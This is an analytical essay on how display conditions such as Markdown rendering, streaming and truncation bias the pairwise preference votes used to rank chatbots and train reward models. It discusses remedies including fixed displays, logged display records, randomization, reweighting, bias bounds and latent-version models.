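| Users will see a different mix of relevant displays | Raters preferred A under the conditions in which they voted |

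### The text fixes what the rater saw

A site can make this true by giving every rater the same renderer, window size and streaming pace, and requiring them to scroll to the end before voting. Chen's team recommends that arenas either show every answer under the same conditions or record the caching, streaming pace and display of reasoning, and adjust for them.

Freezing the display limits the conclusions that the labels can support. Votes collected in a window that displays tables well don't show which responses people would prefer on a phone that displays them badly. A frozen display can also be unfair to some responses. If the window always hides everything after the first 300 words, the text still determines what the rater sees, but raters judge long answers without their endings. The frozen display should therefore show every response in full. A public site may also have to turn away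 volunteers whose devices can't reproduce the display.

Recording how each response was displayed keeps the natural variety in displays. A useful record would include the renderer, the window size, the side of the screen the response was on, the parts that scrolled into view and the time at which each piece of text appeared. These records need little storage, but detailed information about a device can help identify its owner, so a public release might have to leave some of it out.

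The record should also include the probability with which the site chose each display. On compar:IA, Chen's team had to infer from the logs which answers were eligible for a replay. For 509 of the 8,604 replays, the logs contain no earlier answer that could have been the source, because the public release omits some conversations. The share of eligible answers that were replays rose from 42% to 74% after 5 April, probably because someone changed a setting. An analyst who pooled all the weeks could mistake a change in the visitors or their questions for an effect of the display. A column giving the probability of a replay would have prevented both problems.

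A developer who records the display can treat each combination of text and display as a separate treatment. VanderWeele and Hernán warn that small samples for each version may limit this approach. If 1,000 votes on a pair are spread evenly over 20 displays, each display has 50. A 60% preference among 50 votes has a 95% confidence interval from about 46% to 74%, so it doesn't establish which answer people prefer.

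Neither freezing nor recording shows what a rater noticed. A log can show that a paragraph was on the screen, but the rater may not have read it.

### The remaining variation was irrelevant

To test this, a developer can have the same pair relabelled with only the display changed. This is the substitution test carried out as an experiment, and its cost depends on the size of the effect. For two separate groups of raters, the usual formula for the number of labels needed in each display is

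n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the vote shares the developer expects in the two displays. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, which means that the test will wrongly report a difference 5% of the time if there is none. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, which means that the test will detect a difference of the expected size 80% of the time.

On compar:IA, identical text won 57% of its decisive votes when streamed and 29% when replayed. The formula gives

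7.84 × (0.245 + 0.206) / 0.28² ≈ 45 labels per display.

A difference between 55% and 50% is much harder to detect:

7.84 × (0.2475 + 0.25) / 0.05² ≈ 1,560 labels per display.

The effect is less than a fifth as large, but the test needs about 35 times as many labels.

A small test that finds no difference is weak evidence that the display doesn't matter. With 45 labels per display, the chance of detecting a difference between 55% and 50% is about 8%. Even if 1,560 raters per display split identically, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would extend about 3.5 percentage points in either direction. The developer therefore has to decide how large a difference it can ignore.

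Few developers can afford 3,120 votes on every pair. They could spread the votes over many pairs, with one or two per pair in each display, but this measures only the average effect. If rendering helps tables and hurts poems, the two effects may cancel out, so it would be better to test the main kinds of response separately. The formula also assumes independent votes, and twenty votes from one person are less informative than one vote from each of twenty people.

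Another option is to ask the same raters twice. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that single votes from anonymous raters reveal only the average preference for each pair. An even split could mean that everyone chooses at random, that half the raters firmly prefer one answer and half the other, or that nobody has a preference but the form doesn't allow a tie. Repeated votes can separate random choice from firm disagreement. If a vote for A counts as +1 and a vote for B as −1, the covariance between a rater's two votes measures how much raters differ in their lasting preferences.

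Unrecorded displays can make this covariance misleading. Suppose every rater chooses A with probability 0.9 when its table appears correctly and 0.1 when it doesn't, and the two displays are equally common. If each rater uses the same device both times, the covariance is 0.64, and the raters seem to belong to two groups with different tastes. If the site chooses the display independently each time, the covariance is zero, and the same people seem to vote at random. The decision rule that Saravanan and colleagues propose would favour personalizing the chatbot in the first case and treating the disagreement as noise in the second, although in both cases the developer should fix the table.

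Some people would object that anyone who relabels is looking for a preference that doesn't exist. Nobody has ever judged a text without seeing or hearing it in some form, and people often form their preferences while judging. Ghafouri and colleagues cite the finding that people choose differently when given a "90% survival rate" than when given a "10% mortality rate", though the two phrases contain the same information. On this view, a label can only describe one person's experience of one screen, not the text itself.

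This is true of a single label, but "A is the better text" can also mean that people would prefer A in each of the displays they are likely to get. Relabelling can test that claim. If A wins 60% of the votes in one display and 58% in the other, we can reasonably say that people prefer the text. If it wins 88% and 27%, the objection holds, and the developer has to specify a display. Ghafouri and colleagues take a similar view of unstable preferences. If a rater chooses A in 75% of contexts, they accept that training on that choice can be defensible, but not if the variation comes from features the model shouldn't learn, such as presentation order.

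### Relevant variation was balanced

Randomly assigning responses to raters makes the groups of raters comparable, but not the displays. A's table will still break on some phones while B's paragraph looks fine, no matter how the site assigns the responses. Schwartz and colleagues imagined a cycling trial with the same problem, in which some routes were hilly and others flat.

Knaeble and colleagues illustrate the difference with a randomized trial of a Covid-19 vaccine. In the placebo group, 162 of 21,720 people developed the disease, compared with 8 of 21,728 in the vaccinated group. Participants didn't know which injection they had received, so the vaccinated group had no special reason to stop taking precautions. If they had known, some might have washed their hands less, and the trial would have measured the combined effect of the vaccine and that change in behaviour. Assignment would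 still have been random, but the result would have been a less accurate measure of the vaccine's own effect.

A rating site can't hide the display from raters, but it can choose the display for each response by a second random draw, made without regard to the text.

Social scientists already run experiments of this kind, called conjoint experiments, in which people choose between two profiles with randomly chosen attributes, such as a political candidate's age, party and experience. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) defines the effect of an attribute as the average change in the probability that people choose a profile when only that attribute changes. Because the attributes are random, the difference between two observed averages estimates this effect if consistency holds, earlier choices don't influence later ones, and the order of the profiles doesn't matter. A rating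 site could treat the display as one more attribute. The difference in win rates between rendered and raw answers would then estimate the average effect of rendering, and A and B would appear in the same displays.

The site would have to show some raters a display it expects them to dislike. The number of combinations also grows quickly. Five features with two settings each give 32 displays for one response and 1,024 for a pair. A developer can estimate the average effect of each feature without testing every combination, but might then miss an unusually harmful combination. Some combinations are impossible. A window that holds 300 words can't cut off a 50-word answer, so randomization can't make truncation independent of length, and the site has to stop truncating answers instead.

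The random draw on compar:IA applied only to answers that the site had stored, so it didn't balance the displays across all models and prompts. When Chen's team compared eligible answers from the same week, the replayed ones came from models that were about 14% smaller. The replayed answers were also 5.5 percentage points more likely to come from models that visitors had chosen themselves. Both differences almost disappeared among answers by the same model to the same prompt. A leaderboard that used the votes without adjustment could have penalized smaller models because the site replayed their answers more often.

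A developer might reply that errors like this average out. If the displays are balanced, this is a better argument than it may seem. Suppose a poor display lowers the reward of any response by the same amount, e, and the site draws the two displays independently. Comparisons in which only A looks bad are then as common as those in which only B does. If A's reward is normally higher by Δ, its average share over these two kinds of comparison is

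[σ(Δ − e) + σ(Δ + e)] / 2.

When Δ is positive, A is the better text and its average share of the votes is above 50%, however large e is. For example, with Δ = 0.41 and e = 1.18, A wins 32% of the votes when only A looks bad and 83% when only B does, an average of 57%.

The same calculation supports the argument that only the ranking matters. A developer who generates 64 answers and keeps the one with the highest score doesn't care how far ahead it is. Balanced errors make its lead smaller but leave the order unchanged, so neither argument is wrong here.

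But raw Markdown lowers some responses' reward more than others'. It can ruin A's table and leave B's paragraph untouched, in which case the winner may depend on how common raw Markdown is. If A also gets the poor display more often than B, collecting more votes makes the developer more confident in the wrong order. The size of the reward difference also matters in reinforcement learning, because training weighs reward against a penalty for drifting from the starting model. A smaller difference leads to a smaller change in the chatbot.

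### Users will see the same mix

An experiment that shows every value of an attribute equally often can still average over the wrong mix of cases. De la Cuesta, Egami and Imai (2022) found in *Improving the External Validity of Conjoint Analysis* that 88% of the conjoint studies they reviewed gave every value of an attribute the same probability. In one such study, Ono and Burden asked Americans to choose between imaginary candidates, and being female lowered a congressional candidate's support by only 0.09 percentage points. When De la Cuesta and his co-authors averaged over the characteristics of real members of Congress instead, women were at a disadvantage as Republicans and had an advantage as Democrats. The original average didn't show this because it included many unrealistic candidates.

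The best time to correct the mix is before collecting any votes. If 40% of an app's users will see rendered Markdown, the site can show it to 40% of raters. Matching several features at once requires data on how often they occur together. De la Cuesta and colleagues also describe a simpler design that needs only each feature's frequency, but it assumes that no three features interact.

A developer who already has votes with recorded displays can reweight them. The weight of each vote is the proportion of users who will see that display divided by the proportion of raters who saw it. Take the earlier example, in which 800 raters saw rendered Markdown and chose y 88% of the time, while 200 saw raw Markdown and chose it 27% of the time. For an app that renders Markdown for 40% of its users, the weights are 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 and 0.6/0.2 = 3. The weighted share is

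0.4 × 0.88 + 0.6 × 0.27 ≈ 51%,

compared with 76% in the original data. The large weights also reduce precision. A common approximation divides the square of the total weight by the sum of the squared weights, which here gives 1,000²/2,000 = 500. The 1,000 weighted votes are therefore about as informative as 500 votes with equal weights.

Medical researchers use similar methods to apply the results of a trial to patients outside it. *Counterfactual prediction from machine learning models* (Voter, Dahabreh and colleagues, 2025) lists the assumptions. The treatment must have no hidden versions that affect the outcome, and taking part in the study must affect people only through the treatment they get. The recorded characteristics must account for any relevant differences between the trial and the target population. The trial must also include every kind of patient found in that population.

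*Transporting results in an observational epidemiology setting* also requires that everyone in the study have some chance of receiving each version of the treatment. For labels, this means that reweighting can't make up for missing votes on a display that nobody saw. If all the raters read the responses, the developer of a voice assistant can't give more weight to those who listened. *Transportability Analyses in Comparative Effectiveness Research*, a framework endorsed by a society of pharmacoepidemiologists, describes how researchers check for such gaps before they estimate anything.

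In almost every preference dataset, raters see two answers, while users normally see one. On compar:IA, the drop in thumbs-ups for a replay depended partly on how the answer beside it appeared, and votes between two answers include no cases where an answer was shown alone. Ratings of single answers would be closer to what users see, but they are a different kind of label.

Someone could also question whether a developer should try to remove the effect of the display at all. Users receive a service that includes the delivery as well as the text. If they like answers that stream, a vote for a streamed answer reflects something they value, and correcting for the streaming discards that information. Chen's team agrees that a leaderboard meant to measure the whole service should include delivery in its score. The argument holds when users will receive answers the same way the raters did, and when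 the people who use the scores can decide how answers are delivered.

A preference caused by display speed doesn't justify crediting the text in a reward model. Training can change a chatbot's words but not the speed at which the site displays them. If streamed answers win, the reward model will favour whatever wording was more common in them. Votes also measure a service incompletely, since they don't record when a long wait stops people from asking follow-up questions. Chen's team therefore suggests reporting preference scores together with how often people continue the conversation.

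### Bounding the bias when the display is unknown

Developers can't reweight an old dataset with no record of the displays, but they can estimate how wrong its vote shares might be. Knaeble and colleagues propose a method for treatments that people either receive or don't. For person i, let g₁(i) be the probability of the outcome when the treatment arises naturally minus the probability when someone imposes it. Let g₀(i) be the same difference without the treatment. The bias for that person is

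K(i) = g₁(i) − g₀(i),

and K is the average over everyone. If the two differences are equal, K is zero even though the versions matter.

The analysis starts with the difference that would arise naturally. Researchers find a lower bound L and an upper bound U for it, allowing for differences between the people who get the treatment and those who don't. They then subtract K to bound the effect of imposing the treatment, τ:

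L − K < τ < U − K.

In the golf example, Knaeble and colleagues assume that half of the variation in who putts and who scores well is predictable before the first shot. This gives L = 0.05 and U = 0.43, so differences in skill can't explain the whole association between putting and a low score. But they consider K ≥ 0.05 plausible, because a golfer usually putts when the ball has landed in a good position. The lower bound on τ then falls to zero or below, so putting may not have helped. In a large randomized experiment, L and U are almost equal, but K can still be large.

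To apply this to preference rates, suppose raters compare A and B separately with a third answer, C. The outcome is a win over C, and "imposing" A or B means showing it in the target display. Suppose also that the site assigns the pairs to raters at random, and A wins 62% of its votes while B wins 54%. Ignoring sampling error, L and U are then both about 8 percentage points. If the site's displays raised A's win rate by between 0 and 12 points and B's by between 0 and 3, K could be anywhere from −3 to 12. The true difference would lie between −4 and 11 points, so either text could be better. If the developer had good evidence that the displays raised A's rate by no more than 4 points, the true difference would lie between 4 and 11, and A would be better.

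A direct vote between A and B produces only one share, so it requires only one correction. Suppose A wins 60% of the votes, and a poor display lowers an answer's reward by 1.18, as the compar:IA results imply. If the site always displayed A well and displayed B poorly in at most 20% of comparisons, A would have won between 55% and 60% of the votes with equal displays. The preference for A would disappear only if the site had displayed B poorly in about 38% of comparisons.

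The value of K has to come from knowledge of the site and its raters, because it can't be worked out from the labels. A range wide enough to safely include the true value may be too wide to be useful. Relabelling a sample of the old pairs in known displays would provide some evidence for choosing the range.

### Inferring the versions from the outcomes

Yoshikawa and Kawano (2026), in *Identification and Estimation under Multiple Versions of Treatment*, try to estimate the effect of each version without a record of which one each person received. They use a mixture of experts, a statistical model that combines several simpler models.

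Suppose a school programme has two unrecorded versions, and the pupils' test scores cluster around 55 and 75. The model assumes that a different version produced each cluster. In simplified notation, the distribution of scores among pupils in the programme is

f(Y | X) = sum over all v of π(v | X) × f(Y | v, X).

Y is a pupil's score, and X is what the researchers know about that pupil. π(v | X) is the probability that such a pupil received version v, and f(Y | v, X) is a normal distribution of scores under that version.

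A computer guesses the unknown numbers in this formula and uses them to calculate the probability that each pupil received each version. It then uses those probabilities to improve the guess, and repeats the two steps until the fit stops improving. The final calculation estimates what the average score would have been if everyone had received a given version, giving more weight to pupils who probably received that version but had been unlikely to.

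This works only under strong assumptions. The observed outcome must be the potential outcome for the version the person received. X must include everything that affects both the version and the outcome, and everyone must have some chance of getting each version. Researchers also have to fix the number of versions in advance. The most unusual assumption is causal alignment, which requires each cluster to correspond to one or more real versions. Versions that share a cluster must lead to the same outcome for any given person. Yoshikawa and Kawano generated their simulated data so that alignment held, and they point out that the simulations therefore don't test it.

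Preference labels don't suit this method well because each label is either 1 or 0, so they can't form clusters the way test scores can. A 76% vote share could come from one display with an 88% share, seen by 80% of raters, and another with a 27% share, seen by the other 20%. It could also come from two equally common displays with shares of 92% and 60%, or from a single display. If each rater votes once, these situations produce the same data, however many people vote. Information about devices might help, but the answer would then depend heavily on the formula the researchers chose to link devices to votes.

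Repeated votes contain more information. *Identifying Behavioral Types* (2026) shows that, in general, researchers can recover hidden types and their choice probabilities if they observe people on several occasions. Suppose each rater judges the same pair three times in the same display, and the votes are independent apart from the effect of that display. The proportion of raters who choose y all three times would be:

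| Vote shares in the displays | Raters who choose y three times |
|---|---|
| 88% and 27%, for 80% and 20% of raters | 55% |
| 92% and 60%, for half the raters each | 50% |
| 76% in a single display | 44% |

These figures could distinguish the three cases, but real raters may remember their earlier votes and repeat them. Comparing more than two responses at a time could also help. According to *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025), choices between pairs can't show whether the appeal of two responses rises and falls together, so the paper uses choices among three. For example, the appeal of two answers with tables would rise and fall together if it depended on the same renderer.

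Causal alignment would still be doubtful. A group of raters who dislike tables would produce the same votes as a group whose screens displayed the table badly, so the model can't distinguish the two. Phone users may also differ from laptop users in ways that X doesn't include, and some of them may have no chance of getting the laptop display.

Preference datasets also have too few labels for the method. The simulations used 500 to 2,000 observations for two or three treatments, but in a preference dataset every pair of responses is a separate treatment, often with only one label. The method would better suit a few responses that hundreds of people had rated on a sliding scale, with some information about their devices. A team that can still collect such ratings would do better to record the display.
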